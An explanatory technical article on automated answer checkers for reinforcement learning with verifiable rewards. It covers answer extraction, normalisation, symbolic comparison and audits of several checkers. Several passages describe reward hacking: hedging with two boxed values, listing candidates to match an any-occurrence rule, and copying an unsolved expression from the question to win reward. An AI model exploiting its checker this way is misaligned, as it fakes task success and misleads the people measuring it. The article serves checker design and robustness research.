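# Rejecting ambiguous outputs versus lenient parsing in automated answer checkers

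## How an answer checker turns a response into a reward

An automated answer checker is a program that compares a language model's response with a reference answer and returns a verdict, usually right or wrong. Many papers call this a verifier. Developers use answer checkers to score models on benchmarks and to train them. During training, the verdict becomes a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make responses like the rewarded ones more probable.

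Models write free text, which does not always contain one clear answer. A response may break off before its conclusion, state the conclusion in notation that the checker cannot read, or give two values without choosing between them. A checker that searches such a response for any acceptable answer will sometimes reward wrong work, while one that rejects every unclear response will sometimes withhold reward from correct work.

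The training method here is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for the later stages of training open models, introduced the name. Earlier recipes took the reward from a reward model, a second neural network that estimates how good a response is. RLVR replaces the reward model with a verification function, which returns a fixed reward (10 in *Tulu 3*) if the response is correct and 0 otherwise. The model being trained is called the policy, the usual reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions. Here the actions are tokens, the words and word fragments that make up the response.

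### Five stages

Suppose a school math problem gives two angles of a triangle as 48 and 70 degrees and asks for the third. The reference answer is 62. The prompt includes an instruction to put the final answer inside the LaTeX command `\boxed{}`. The policy writes that the angles of a triangle add up to 180, that 48 + 70 = 118, and that 180 − 118 = 62. It ends with `\boxed{62.0}`.

The checker begins with *extraction*, which selects the part of the response that counts as the final answer, here the contents of the box. The rest of the response, including the reasoning, does not affect the verdict. Some checkers look for a phrase instead of a box. For example, the verifier in *Omni-R1* (2026), a project on models that reason over images as well as text, searches for a marker such as "Final Answer:".

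*Normalisation* then removes differences in writing that carry no meaning. Omni-R1's verifier strips white space, punctuation and stock openings such as "Answer is". This step leaves `62.0` unchanged. Developers can overdo normalisation. NVIDIA's *Equivalence Match*, a documentation page for people who build checkers, warns that open-ended synonym replacement can silently make two different answers equal.

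Up to this point, `62.0` is a string of four characters. *Parsing* turns it into a mathematical object, in this case a number. This step matters more in algebra, where expressions such as x(x + 1) and x² + x are written differently but have the same value.

*Comparison* tests the parsed answer against the reference. If the reference is 62, a response of 62.0 passes when the two are compared as numbers, though they differ as strings. Omni-R1's verifier runs its tests in order of reliability: numerical equality, symbolic equivalence, cautious text matching, then a few special rules for patterns such as multiple-choice letters. A checker that handles only multiple-choice questions can skip parsing and compare the letters.

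The last stage converts the verdict into a reward. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which popularized this kind of training, DeepSeek-AI gave answers to mathematics problems a reward of 1 if they matched the reference and 0 otherwise. Omni-R1 gives a reward between 0 and 1 depending on how closely the answer matches. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* that many systems use only two reward values to reduce reward hacking, in which a model raises its measured reward without doing the intended task.

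None of the five stages needs a neural network, which was much of the appeal. DeepSeek-AI explained in *DeepSeek-R1* that it had seen neural reward models succumb to reward hacking in large-scale training, and that retraining them takes computing power and complicates the pipeline. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) had already called rule-based checking "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". Fixed rules also need little computing power and give the same verdict on the same text every time. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) treat the idea that such rules are hard to game as an assumption, and much of their survey concerns cases where it fails.

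### Three kinds of unclear answer

At least three different failures can occur before the checker compares answers, and it is easy to label them all "wrong answer".

Sometimes the checker finds no answer. The policy may have run out of tokens before writing a boxed answer, or ignored the instruction to use a box. A checker in NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.environments.dapo_math_verifier* takes the last passage that follows "Answer:". If there is none, it substitutes the string "[INVALID]", which is marked wrong like any other incorrect answer. By contrast, the evaluator in HKUST NLP's *(Math) Evalution* tries the box, then the text around the word "answer", and by default falls back on the last number in the response. *Tulu 3* likewise took the final number as the answer to problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

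A fallback like this can make a missing answer look like a wrong one. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's handbook of failed training runs, describes an evaluation in which the model's reasoning used up its 512-token budget before it gave a boxed answer. The fallback rule picked up an intermediate number instead, and the model looked broken. The same model scored 90.5% after Verma raised the token budget, turned off reasoning mode and extracted answers only from boxes. Verma made all three changes at once, so the improvement does not show how much strict extraction contributed.

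In other responses, the checker finds an answer but cannot parse it. The string may contain an unfamiliar symbol, an unbalanced bracket or an expression that crashes the parser. The mathematics checker in CAMEL-AI's *Source code for camel.verifiers.math_verifier* returns an error status when it cannot parse the solution or the reference, and reserves "incorrect" for answers it has parsed. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) argues that published results should also separate parsing errors from incorrect answers, and measures coverage, the share of inputs on which a checker returns any verdict. One checker it audited had 87.3% coverage and accepted every correct answer it judged, so all of its failures were failures to parse. A training algorithm cannot use an error status, so someone still has to decide what reward to assign it.

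Finally, the checker may find several answers that disagree, often because the response hedges by offering incompatible values without committing to one. This can also happen without hedging. For example, HKUST NLP's documentation includes a solution to a problem that uses the box as a symbol, apparently for the number of divisors of the value inside it. The solution therefore boxes 11, 20 and 12 along the way and then states in plain words that the answer is 6, so a rule that takes the last box would extract 12.

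A strict checker gives no reward unless it finds exactly one readable answer in the required form. A lenient checker searches for, repairs or interprets an answer before it compares anything.

| What the checker meets | Strict checker | Lenient checker |
|---|---|---|
| No answer in the required place | No reward | Searches the rest of the text, for instance for the last number |
| An answer that it cannot parse | No reward | Repairs the string, for instance by deleting a unit, and tries again |
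| Several answers that disagree | No reward | Picks one, for instance the last, or accepts if any of them matches |

A checker that is strict in this sense rejects unclear answers but can still be lenient when comparing clear ones. Verma advises developers to "refuse to guess" and gives code for an extractor that returns nothing unless the response contains exactly one box. The same recipe then compares answers by value, so 1/2 matches 0.5. Working software often combines strictness and leniency in other ways. The parser for competition mathematics in PyTorch's TorchRL library reads the policy's answer only from designated answer tags, but can then pass it to a library that recognises equivalent expressions.

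### One failure each

Suppose a response to the triangle problem reasons correctly and ends with `\boxed{62^\circ}`, which is LaTeX for 62°. Both checkers extract `62^\circ`. The strict checker requires a bare number, so it cannot parse the degree mark and gives no reward. The lenient checker deletes the mark, reads 62 and gives the full reward. The strict checker's rejection of a correct answer is a false negative, or false rejection.

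*Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (2026) describes an audit of a checker that marked 62° wrong against a reference of 62 because normalisation had failed to remove a typeset degree mark. Correcting the fault changed 237 of 57,600 verdicts (about 0.4%), all from incorrect to correct. The faulty checker had also supplied the rewards for one group of training runs, so those policies were trained on rewards that included its errors.

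Now suppose a second response leaves open whether the question means the angle inside the triangle or the one outside it, and ends with "`\boxed{118}` or `\boxed{62}`". The strict checker finds two boxes and gives no reward. A lenient checker that takes the last box extracts 62 and gives full reward. This is a false positive, a wrong answer that the checker accepts. Calling the response wrong is a decision about what the reward is for, and Gupta and Joshi make the general point that the intended reward is already a choice. Here the response counts as wrong because the question has one answer and the response gives two.

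Whether hedging earns the reward also depends on which lenient rule the checker uses. If the checker takes the last box, a response that boxes two values, one of them correct, earns the reward only if the correct value comes second. NVIDIA's sample code for symbolic checking includes an alternative rule that declares a match if any extracted candidate equals any reference candidate. Under that rule, the response earns the reward in either order, provided extraction returns both values.

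To compare checkers, researchers count such errors over many responses. The counts below are invented, for 1,000 responses of which 600 are correct.

| | Strict: accepted | Strict: rejected | Lenient: accepted | Lenient: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 correct responses | 540 | 60 (false negatives) | 588 | 12 (false negatives) |
| 400 wrong responses | 4 (false positives) | 396 | 40 (false positives) | 360 |

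Precision is the share of accepted responses that are correct. The strict checker's precision is 540 out of 544, or 0.99, and the lenient checker's is 588 out of 628, or 0.94. Recall is the share of correct responses that the checker accepts, which is 0.90 for the strict checker and 0.98 for the lenient one. Gupta and Joshi cite figures similar to the strict checker's for rule-based checkers on mathematics, with a precision of at least 0.99 and an average recall of 0.86 to 0.93.

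Precision depends on the policy as well as the checker. Suppose only 100 of the 1,000 responses are correct, as might happen on hard problems, and both checkers' error rates, and therefore their recall, stay the same. The strict checker now accepts 90 correct responses and 9 wrong ones, for a precision of 0.91. The lenient checker accepts 98 correct responses and 90 wrong ones, so nearly half of the responses it rewards are wrong.

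### From reward to update

A reward changes the policy only by way of a training algorithm. The usual choice in RLVR is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The policy writes a group of responses to the same problem, 16 of them in the case of *DeepSeek-R1*, and the checker scores each one. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each response *i*:

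A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The update raises the probability of a response's tokens if the response scores above its group's average (a positive advantage) and lowers it if the response scores below (a negative advantage). Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so the update makes sound reasoning more or less likely along with the final answer. Two other terms in the algorithm restrain each update. One limits how much the change in a token's probability can count, and the other penalises distance from a reference model.

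When rewards are 0 or 1 and a share *p* of the group earns the reward, each rewarded response has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and each of the others has −√(p/(1 − p)). A rewarded response therefore has a larger advantage when fewer responses in the group earn the reward. If all the rewards in a group are equal, every numerator is zero and the group gives no gradient. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations such as the one in *OR Else* (2026) add a small constant to the denominator.

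If three responses in a group of eight are correct and the checker accepts all three, each has an advantage of +1.29. If it rejects one of them for writing the answer as 62°, that response's advantage drops to −0.58 and the other two rise to +1.73. The update then discourages a sound derivation because of a degree sign. Verma describes the result of such errors as a model that learns to imitate the parser's preferences.

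In the other group, all eight responses are wrong, and one of them is the hedge. If the checker accepts the hedge, its advantage is +2.65, larger than that of any correct response in the first group, and the other seven responses get −0.38 each. If the checker rejects it, all eight rewards are zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

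## Finding the final answer in a response

If extraction selects the wrong part of a response, careful parsing afterwards cannot correct the error. Developers use at least four extraction rules. From strictest to loosest, the rules accept the contents of a required tag, the contents of the last box, the last number in the text, or the reference answer wherever it appears. Each rule rejects some correct responses and accepts some wrong ones. The examples below use the triangle problem, where the reference answer is 62.

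| Rule | A correct response that it misses | A wrong response that it credits |
|---|---|---|
| One required tag | "The third angle is 62", with no tag | Puts 62 in the tag, then concludes that the angle is 118 |
| Last box | Boxes 62, then boxes 180 while checking the sum | "The third angle is 118, which leaves `\boxed{62}` outside the triangle" |
| Last number | "The third angle is 62, so the three add up to 180" | "The third angle is 118, not 62" |
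| Any occurrence of the reference | "The third angle is sixty-two degrees" | "62 and 118 make a straight line, so the third angle is 118" |

### Tags, boxes and numbers

The checker in PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.envs.llm.reward.math* reads the first pair of answer tags in a response. If the policy revises its answer in a second pair, the checker still grades the first. By default, a correct tagged answer earns 1, a wrong tagged answer earns 0.1, and a response without tags earns 0, even if its answer is correct.

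XTuner, an open-source toolkit for training language models, has a checker for GSM8K that by default requires four hash signs before the answer, as in GSM8K's own solutions. According to a comment in the code, this requirement "also tests the formatting of the model". If there are several such answers, the checker takes the last. The search pattern accepts digits, commas and full stops, so if the model writes "62." after the hash signs, the checker extracts the full stop too, compares "62." with "62" as strings, and rejects a correct answer.

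Boxed answers are harder to extract because LaTeX answers often contain braces of their own. In `\boxed{\frac{1}{2}}`, a search that stops at the first closing brace returns `\frac{1`. NVIDIA's code avoids this by matching braces. It finds the last `\boxed{`, adds one to a counter at each opening brace, subtracts one at each closing brace, and stops when the counter returns to zero. If the response ends before that, the code returns nothing.

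NVIDIA's guidance for developers recommends taking the last marker so that intermediate reasoning does not count as the answer. This works for a model that boxes intermediate results before its final answer. It fails when the last box holds something other than the final answer, as in the divisor problem from HKUST NLP.

ModelScope's *Source code for trinity.utils.math_eval_utils*, a module adapted from the evaluation code for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math models, also matches braces, but if a box never closes, it reads as far as the first closing brace or dollar sign, or to the end of the text if there is neither. If the correct answer is 62 and a response runs out of tokens at `\boxed{62` while writing 625, the function extracts 62 and the wrong answer passes. The function also looks for the word "boxed", not the full LaTeX command. HKUST NLP's solution to the divisor problem ends with a note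 that "we have not boxed the correct answer", and ModelScope's function would extract the words that follow "boxed" in that note.

The last-number rule doesn't require the policy to format its answer in a particular way, so it is useful for models that don't follow formatting instructions. It only works if the answer is a number. If the reference is x² + x, for example, the rule can at best extract the exponent, 2.

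Under the any-occurrence rule, the checker searches the response for the reference answer and accepts if it finds it, without extracting a final answer. How often it accepts a wrong response depends on the problem. A reference of 3,456 will rarely appear by accident, while a reference of 7 could appear in almost any page of arithmetic. A policy can also raise its chances of being accepted by listing several candidates.

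Math-Verify, a Hugging Face library for comparing mathematical answers, tries its search patterns in order from the most specific answer format to the most general, according to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms. If a pattern matches more than once, the library tries the last match first.

### Search limits and fallbacks

Developers also limit how much of the response the checker reads. NVIDIA's version of the mathematics verifier from DAPO, an RLVR recipe from ByteDance, keeps only the last 300 characters. According to a comment in the code, the longest answer in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, has 159 characters. XTuner uses the same limit because pattern matching can be slow on very long strings and the final answer is usually at the end. The limit can also prevent false positives. If the policy writes "Answer: 62" early on, abandons that answer and keeps writing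 until it runs out of tokens, the abandoned answer will usually fall outside the last 300 characters.

By default, the DAPO verifier reads the text after the last "Answer:". It also has a strict-box option that developers have to switch on. This option shortens the text again, to the last 100 characters, takes the last box that begins there, and accepts it only if its contents match the reference character for character. The default mode normalises the answer and the reference before comparing them, so it accepts "Answer: 62^\circ", while the strict-box option rejects `\boxed{62^\circ}`.

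The shorter limit also causes false rejections. If a policy boxes 62 and then explains why in two sentences, the box may begin more than 100 characters from the end, and the verifier will not find it. The 159-character answer in MATH-500 cannot fit, so the strict-box option would reject every correct response to that problem. Yet it is lenient about hedging. If the last 100 characters contain two boxes, it takes the last one instead of rejecting the response.

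ModelScope's function searches the whole response for a boxed answer. If it finds no box, it looks for a phrase such as "the answer is" and takes the rest of that line. If it finds no such phrase, it takes the last number in the text. A response that states no conclusion therefore still yields an answer if it contains a digit, although the module's documentation describes its parsing as strict.

*SuperRL* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a similar fallback in a training reward. The prompt asked for a boxed answer, and the reward was 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. When the checker found no box or other delimiter, it took the last number in the response.

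In SuperRL, the fallback affects how the policy learns as well as the reward. The method samples several responses to each problem. If at least one earns a reward, the policy learns by reinforcement learning; otherwise, it learns by imitating a worked solution. A single wrong response that happens to end in the right number is therefore enough to stop the policy from seeing the worked solution at that step.

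Training code from Ant Group (2025) takes a more cautious approach. It uses the last-number fallback when reading the reference solution but not when reading the policy's response. A response with no extracted answer gets 0. The code contains no explanation for the difference, but a good argument for it is that reference solutions stay the same throughout training, whereas the policy can adapt to whatever the checker accepts.

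Strict extraction can greatly lower a model's score when the required format conflicts with how the model was trained to answer. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) describes a test of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on MATH-500, with eight responses per problem. The prompt asked for a last line beginning with "Answer:", but the model had been trained to box its answers and often gave only the boxed answer. Its accuracy was 18.55% under the DAPO rule. Adding a fallback to the boxed answer raised this to 78.15%, with the same responses and the same string comparison. On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American competition, the fallback raised accuracy from 5.00% to 73.33%.

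### An audit of three rules

In a small 2026 experiment, a researcher compared three of the rules directly and then used each one as a reward. The experiment used a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, and problems from GSM8K. The researcher prompted the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in answer tags, and limited responses to 512 tokens.

For the audit, the researcher generated 500 responses and had a stronger model, Claude Haiku 4.5, identify the final answer in each. In an earlier test on 50 responses, the model had agreed with hand-made labels on 48, and both disagreements came from errors in the labels, such as 3546 for 3456. The researcher then compared each rule's verdicts with the answers the model identified.

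| Rule | Precision | Recall | Correct responses rejected | Wrong responses accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any occurrence | 0.703 | 0.964 | 5 of 140 | 57 of 360 |
| Last number | 0.962 | 0.914 | 12 of 140 | 5 of 360 |
| Required tag | 0.957 | 0.314 | 96 of 140 | 2 of 360 |

The last-number rule was the most faithful overall, though it sometimes failed because a response restated the context after its answer, for instance by giving a price and then the number of days it covered. The any-occurrence rule accepted 16% of the wrong responses, mostly because the reference answer appeared somewhere in the working. The tag rule accepted almost no wrong responses but rejected more than two thirds of the correct ones. Most of these rejections were for missing tags, since the model used them in fewer than half of its responses before training.

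These figures describe one small model answering easy questions with whole-number answers. On problems with algebraic answers, the last-number rule would do much worse.

### The same rules as rewards

The researcher also trained the model with GRPO on 100 GSM8K problems, sampling eight responses to each. One of the first three runs rewarded using the tags, another rewarded accuracy under the any-occurrence rule, and another used a weighted sum of the two rewards (0.3 for format and 0.7 for accuracy). The accuracies below use the last-number rule.

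| Reward | Format compliance, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Format only | 0.438 → 1.000 | 0.228 → 0.025 |
| Accuracy only | 0.390 → 0.062 | 0.258 → 0.335 |
| Both | 0.390 → 0.838 | 0.258 → 0.325 |

With the format-only reward, the model learned to use the tags almost at once. After 20 steps, compliance had reached 0.967, but accuracy had dropped to 0.060. The researcher argues that once every response in a group has the right format, all rewards are equal and nothing in the training signal protects accuracy. That can explain why accuracy never recovered, but not why it fell so far in the first 20 steps, when compliance was still rising. Part of the apparent collapse could be an extraction error, because the audit had tested the last-number rule only on responses from before training, and the researcher did not run the judge on these later ones.

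With the accuracy-only reward, the model nearly stopped using the tags. This may be peculiar to very small models, because compliance rose from 0.230 to 0.398 in a preliminary run with the same kind of reward and a model three times the size. The combined reward improved both accuracy and compliance, and accuracy ended almost as high as under the accuracy-only reward.

Next, the researcher trained three copies of the model, each with an accuracy reward based on a different extraction rule. The researcher tested each copy with greedy decoding, where the model always chooses the most probable next token, and with sampled decoding, where it draws each token at random according to its probability, as it does during training. The researcher used the judge to score the greedy responses to 50 test problems and the last-number rule to score the sampled responses.

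| Rule used as the reward | Greedy accuracy (judge) | Sampled accuracy (last number) |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.460 | 0.265 |
| Any occurrence | 0.460 | 0.343 |
| Last number | 0.320 | 0.325 |
| Required tag | 0.480 | 0.282 |

As a reward, the rule that had done best in the audit produced the lowest greedy accuracy, well below the untrained model's. It also did not rank first under sampled decoding, even though the same rule supplied both the reward and the score. The researcher had expected it to be the best reward.

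These results are weak evidence for ranking the three rules. The researcher ran each condition with a single random seed, and 100 training problems is very few. With 50 test problems, the gap between 0.460 and 0.320 is seven problems, or about one and a half standard errors if the two sets of results are independent. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The tag rule's lead over the untrained model is one problem.

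The researcher also found no signs that the policy had learned to exploit the last-number rule. It still reasoned step by step, and when it failed on problems the untrained model had solved, it had usually made an arithmetic slip or omitted a percentage. The researcher suggests that training on sampled responses improved the model's average response without keeping its most probable one from getting worse. This fits the rise in sampled accuracy from 0.265 to 0.325, but it does not explain why the same training with the any-occurrence rule left greedy accuracy unchanged.

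### Why a faithful extractor can be a poor reward

An audit can be a poor guide to training because it measures precision and recall only on the responses the model wrote during the audit. Training then shifts the model's responses toward whatever the rule accepts. Five false positives among 360 wrong responses show how often an untrained model ends with the right number by accident, but that rate may be different after thousands of updates that reward ending with that number.

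The change can also improve a poor extractor. Most of the tag rule's false rejections came from missing tags, and a policy can learn to write tags. In the run with that reward, compliance rose from 0.417 to 0.890. The rule's recall probably rose too, since far fewer correct answers would have lacked a tag.

But the rising reward in that run overstated the model's progress. Accuracy rose from 0.100 to 0.270 under the tag rule, but only from 0.265 to 0.282 under the last-number rule. At the start, about 24% of the tagged responses were correct. If that share had stayed the same, the increase in tagging alone would have raised the measured accuracy to 0.214, accounting for about two thirds of the gain. A developer who used the tag rule to both train and evaluate the model would have mistaken most of this formatting improvement for better mathematics.

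The audit also gives little information about how accepted responses are spread across groups, which matters because GRPO learns only from groups whose rewards differ. If all problems were equally hard, the audit's acceptance rates would imply that about 46% of groups of eight start with no rewarded response under the tag rule, compared with 8% under the last-number rule and 2% under the any-occurrence rule. A single accuracy score for the extractor doesn't show this trade-off, in which the any-occurrence rule gives the policy something to learn from in more groups but also rewards some wrong responses.

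Even training that does not reward correct answers can change how well an extractor works. In *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation*, the same Qwen3-8B learned to write shorter solutions by imitating a copy of itself told to be concise. After 100 steps, its responses on MATH-500 were 59% shorter, and many ended with a plain "Answer:" line and no box. Its score rose from 18.55% to 84.97% under the DAPO rule but fell from 96.35% to 93.00% under Math-Verify's default settings.

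Failed extraction caused some of that fall. Math-Verify's default patterns could not find answers such as "Answer: north", which have neither a box nor a number. A second pass, which copied the text after "Answer:" into a box and checked it again, recovered 129 of the 4,000 responses, or 3.23 percentage points. Before training, the same second pass added at most 0.73 points.

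## Parsing the answer and comparing it with the reference

Suppose a bag contains 36 marbles, 12 of them red, and the question asks for the probability of drawing a red one. The reference answer is 1/3. The checker has extracted the policy's boxed answer, which might be `\frac{1}{3}.` with a stray full stop, 12/36, or 0.333.

The full stop doesn't affect whether the answer is correct. Neither do spaces, line breaks or the choice between `\frac` and `\dfrac`, two LaTeX commands that print the same fraction at different sizes. Whether the other differences matter depends on the question. 12/36 is a correct probability, but if the question had been "Write 12/36 in lowest terms", the reference would still be 1/3 and the same response would be wrong because it isn't simplified. Similarly, 0.333 is correct if the question asks for three decimal places and wrong if it asks for an exact value.

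The comparison code usually receives the response and the reference but not the question, so it has to treat both uses of 12/36 alike. Developers choose among three main methods, which give different verdicts on the same answer:

| Contents of the box | String comparison | Numerical comparison, relative tolerance 10⁻⁴ | Exact symbolic comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| `\frac{1}{3}.` | Accepts only if normalisation removes the full stop | Accepts if the parser ignores the full stop | Accepts if the parser ignores the full stop |
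| 12/36 | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| 0.333 | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| 0.33333 | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |

### String comparison and normalisation

NVIDIA advises developers to start with the narrowest rule that accepts every valid answer to the task. Comparing characters is enough for multiple-choice letters. Mathematical answers can be written in more ways, so developers normalise both the answer and the reference before comparing them. The normaliser in ModelScope's module deletes line breaks, final full stops, dollar signs and degree marks, changes `\dfrac` to `\frac`, converts number words to digits, and rewrites 1/3 as `\frac{1}{3}`. The answer with the stray full stop then matches the reference.

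Such lists of rules are easy to get slightly wrong. ModelScope's code deletes percent signs before it looks for `\%`, the LaTeX percent sign, so `50\%` becomes `50\` and doesn't match 50. In May 2026, the developers of the UK AI Security Institute's *MATH*, an implementation of a benchmark of competition problems, corrected its handling of single dollar signs.

Normalisation can also make different answers equal. ModelScope's list of units to delete includes "cm" and "kg", but also "monkey", "soldier" and single letters such as "a" and "c". If the boxed reference is 2 + a and the policy boxes 2 + c, both become "2+" and the wrong answer passes. The string comparison in PyTorch's TorchRL code deletes commas, which helps with numbers like 16,383 but turns the pair "1, 2" into 12.

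TorchRL uses this string comparison only if Math-Verify, an optional package, is missing or raises an error. The same training script can therefore reward different responses on two machines if only one has Math-Verify installed.

### Numerical tolerance

A numerical comparison converts both answers to numbers and accepts small differences, since computers and people both round. With a relative tolerance ε, the checker accepts a response *a* to a reference *r* if

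|a − r| ≤ ε · |r|

If the reference answer r is 1/3 and the relative tolerance ε is 10⁻⁴, the response may be off by at most about 0.000033. The answer 0.33333 is well within this limit, but 0.333 is off by 0.000333, ten times the limit. If the question asked for three decimal places but the dataset stores the exact value, this checker rejects a correctly rounded answer.

A relative tolerance allows no error when the reference is 0, so developers often add an absolute tolerance, a fixed margin that applies to answers of any size. NVIDIA's sample code accepts a response that falls within either a relative or an absolute tolerance of 10⁻⁶. This would be a bad choice for a physics problem about light. If the reference is a wavelength of 5 × 10⁻⁷ metres, an answer of 4 × 10⁻⁷ is wrong by a fifth but passes because it differs by only 10⁻⁷. NVIDIA's documentation tells developers to set tolerances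 from the task's units and expected precision instead of using one constant everywhere.

To handle percentages, ModelScope's code deletes the percent sign and then accepts the reference, a hundredth of it, or a hundred times it. Both 0.5 and 50 therefore match a reference of 50%. But the code applies this rule to every numerical problem, so it would also accept 6,200 in the triangle problem, where the answer is 62.

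### Symbolic comparison

Some equivalent answers are expressions rather than single numbers. To compare x(x + 1) with x² + x, a checker can subtract one from the other and use a computer algebra system to simplify the difference. If the result is 0, the expressions are equal. Math-Verify and many other checkers do this with SymPy, a Python library for algebra.

According to the README for Hugging Face's *Math-Verify*, the library first compares the normalised strings and structure of the two expressions. It then checks whether they are numerically equal to a set precision and whether their difference simplifies to zero, with separate rules for sets, intervals and matrices. This makes it more lenient than the exact comparison in the table, and it can accept 0.333333 for 1/3. Simplifying some expressions can take a very long time, so NVIDIA recommends a time limit.

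The choice between string and symbolic comparison can change a benchmark score considerably. In *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation*, switching from the boxed-answer fallback to Math-Verify raised Qwen3-8B's score on MATH-500 from 78.15% to 96.35%, and Qwen3-14B's from 71.73% to 94.53%. String comparison had rejected equivalent answers such as 0.5 for 1/2 and 2√2 for √8.

The post attributes the whole 18-point gap for the smaller model to symbolic comparison, although Math-Verify also extracts answers differently. The gap was only 2.5 points on the 2024 AIME, where answers are whole numbers and symbolic comparison helps little, which suggests that extraction played a small part.

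Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports a similar change on a much larger scale. The company rescored all 3,751 models on its public leaderboard, using 1,324 hard competition problems. The old evaluator had rejected 0.333333 for 1/3 and "k = 1" for 1. Math-Verify credited models with 61 more correct answers on average, a gain of 4.66 percentage points. It changed extraction, parsing and comparison together, so the gain doesn't measure the effect of comparison alone. The scores of DeepSeek's models almost tripled because the old evaluator could not extract their boxed answers.

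A higher score does not prove that a checker is more accurate, since false positives also raise scores. Math-Verify's README bases its claim to the highest accuracy on a score of 0.1328 on the MATH dataset, compared with 0.1288 for Qwen's evaluator and 0.0802 for another. These scores show that Math-Verify accepted more answers, but someone would have to check the additional answers by hand to show that they were correct.

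### Parsing the reference

The reference answer also passes through a parser, and an error there affects every response to the problem. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), which covers training a family of open reasoning models, calls it crucial to put the reference inside a box before giving it to Math-Verify, because parsing it directly can alter the expression. Skywork's checker first compares the parsed response with the reference as a string, and uses Math-Verify's own comparison only if they differ.

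ModelScope's module applies the same extraction function to the reference as to the response, including the fallback to the last number. If the dataset stores the reference as 1/3 without a box, the function extracts 3. The checker would then reject `\boxed{1/3}` and accept `\boxed{3}`.

TorchRL removes the box around the reference before passing it to Math-Verify. According to Math-Verify's README, the library's LaTeX parser reads an expression only inside a LaTeX environment, such as a box or a pair of dollar signs. A reference such as `\frac{1}{3}` may therefore fail to parse without the box.

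### Why Math-Verify treats the two sides differently

When a problem asks the policy to rewrite an expression, symbolic comparison can accept an answer that leaves the expression unchanged. If the task is to factor x² − 2x + 1, the policy can copy that expression from the question, and symbolic comparison will accept it because it equals the reference, (x − 1)². *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* lists this pair among the correct answers that string comparison rejects and symbolic comparison accepts. The post doesn't give the question, but if it asked for the factored form, the model had not done the task and string comparison was right to reject its answer.

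Math-Verify accepts an interval when the reference is an inequality, but rejects an inequality when the reference is an interval. Suppose the question is "Solve 2 < 2x < 4" and the reference is the interval (1, 2). The inequality in the question describes the same set of numbers as the interval, so a symmetric comparison would let a model earn the reward by copying the question. Hugging Face explains in the README that the asymmetry is deliberate, because a model could otherwise learn to return the inequality unsolved.

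The restriction also denies reward to a policy that solves the problem and writes 1 < x < 2, although most teachers would accept that answer. How often this happens depends on the format of the dataset's references and whether the prompt asks for interval notation. A developer can turn off the restriction with the `allow_set_relation_comp` option, but this removes the protection along with the false rejections.

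The second asymmetry concerns chains of equalities. Math-Verify accepts the response a + 2z = 2z + a = 101 when the reference is 101, because the chain ends in the right number, but it rejects the response 101 when the reference is the whole chain. According to the README, it is hard to tell whether an equation is the answer or the working that leads to a number, so the library relies on the form of the reference. This rule assumes clean references. If a dataset stores the last line of each worked solution as the reference, the rule would reject correct answers that give only the final value.

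Both rules depend on the order of the arguments. Math-Verify takes the reference first and the response second, and a comment in the README's example warns that the order matters. TorchRL passes the response first. If the function works as the README describes, this reverses both rules, so TorchRL would accept a copied inequality when the reference is an interval and reject a chain ending in 101 when the reference is 101.

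Hugging Face also recommends stricter parsing for training rewards than for evaluation. With the recommended reward settings, Math-Verify still handles units and basic LaTeX but does not repair malformed operators or split equations, so that the policy has to write valid LaTeX to earn the reward.

### An audit of four checkers

The faults described so far were found by reading code and documentation, which does not show how common they are. Xin measured them by giving checkers pairs of answers already known to be equal or unequal, so nobody had to label the answers by hand. Some pairs were made by rewriting a reference such as 1/2 without changing its value, for example by adding a full stop or changing `\frac` to `\dfrac`. Rejecting one of these rewrites was a false rejection. Other rewrites changed the value, for example by adding 1, so accepting them was a false positive.

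Xin audited the checker with metamorphic testing, which researchers normally use to test a model by rewriting its input. The audit applied 43 rewrites in 14 categories to 4,990 reference answers, of which 2,990 came from datasets such as GSM8K and MATH and 2,000 were synthetic. Xin added the synthetic answers because sets and intervals made up only 0.1% of the real ones. The audit produced 307,420 verdicts.

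Two of the four checkers were configurations of Math-Verify, one for LaTeX and one for plain expressions such as 1/2. The third was a string normaliser derived from DeepSeekMath's code. The fourth tried an exact string match, then a numerical comparison with a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁴, and then SymPy.

| Checker | Equivalent pairs scored | Accepted | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser | 28,570 | 95.2% | 100.0% |
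| Cascade | 31,266 | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 31,266 | 79.9% | 100.0% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 22,953 | 53.8% | 100.0% |

The two Math-Verify configurations disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs. Xin concludes that a paper that reports accuracy should also give the checker's version and configuration.

#### The contract matrix

The number of scored pairs varies because Xin did not score every checker on every kind of answer. A *contract matrix* records which categories each checker is claimed to handle. The audit counts the rejection of an equivalent answer as a defect if its category is in the checker's contract, and reports it separately otherwise.

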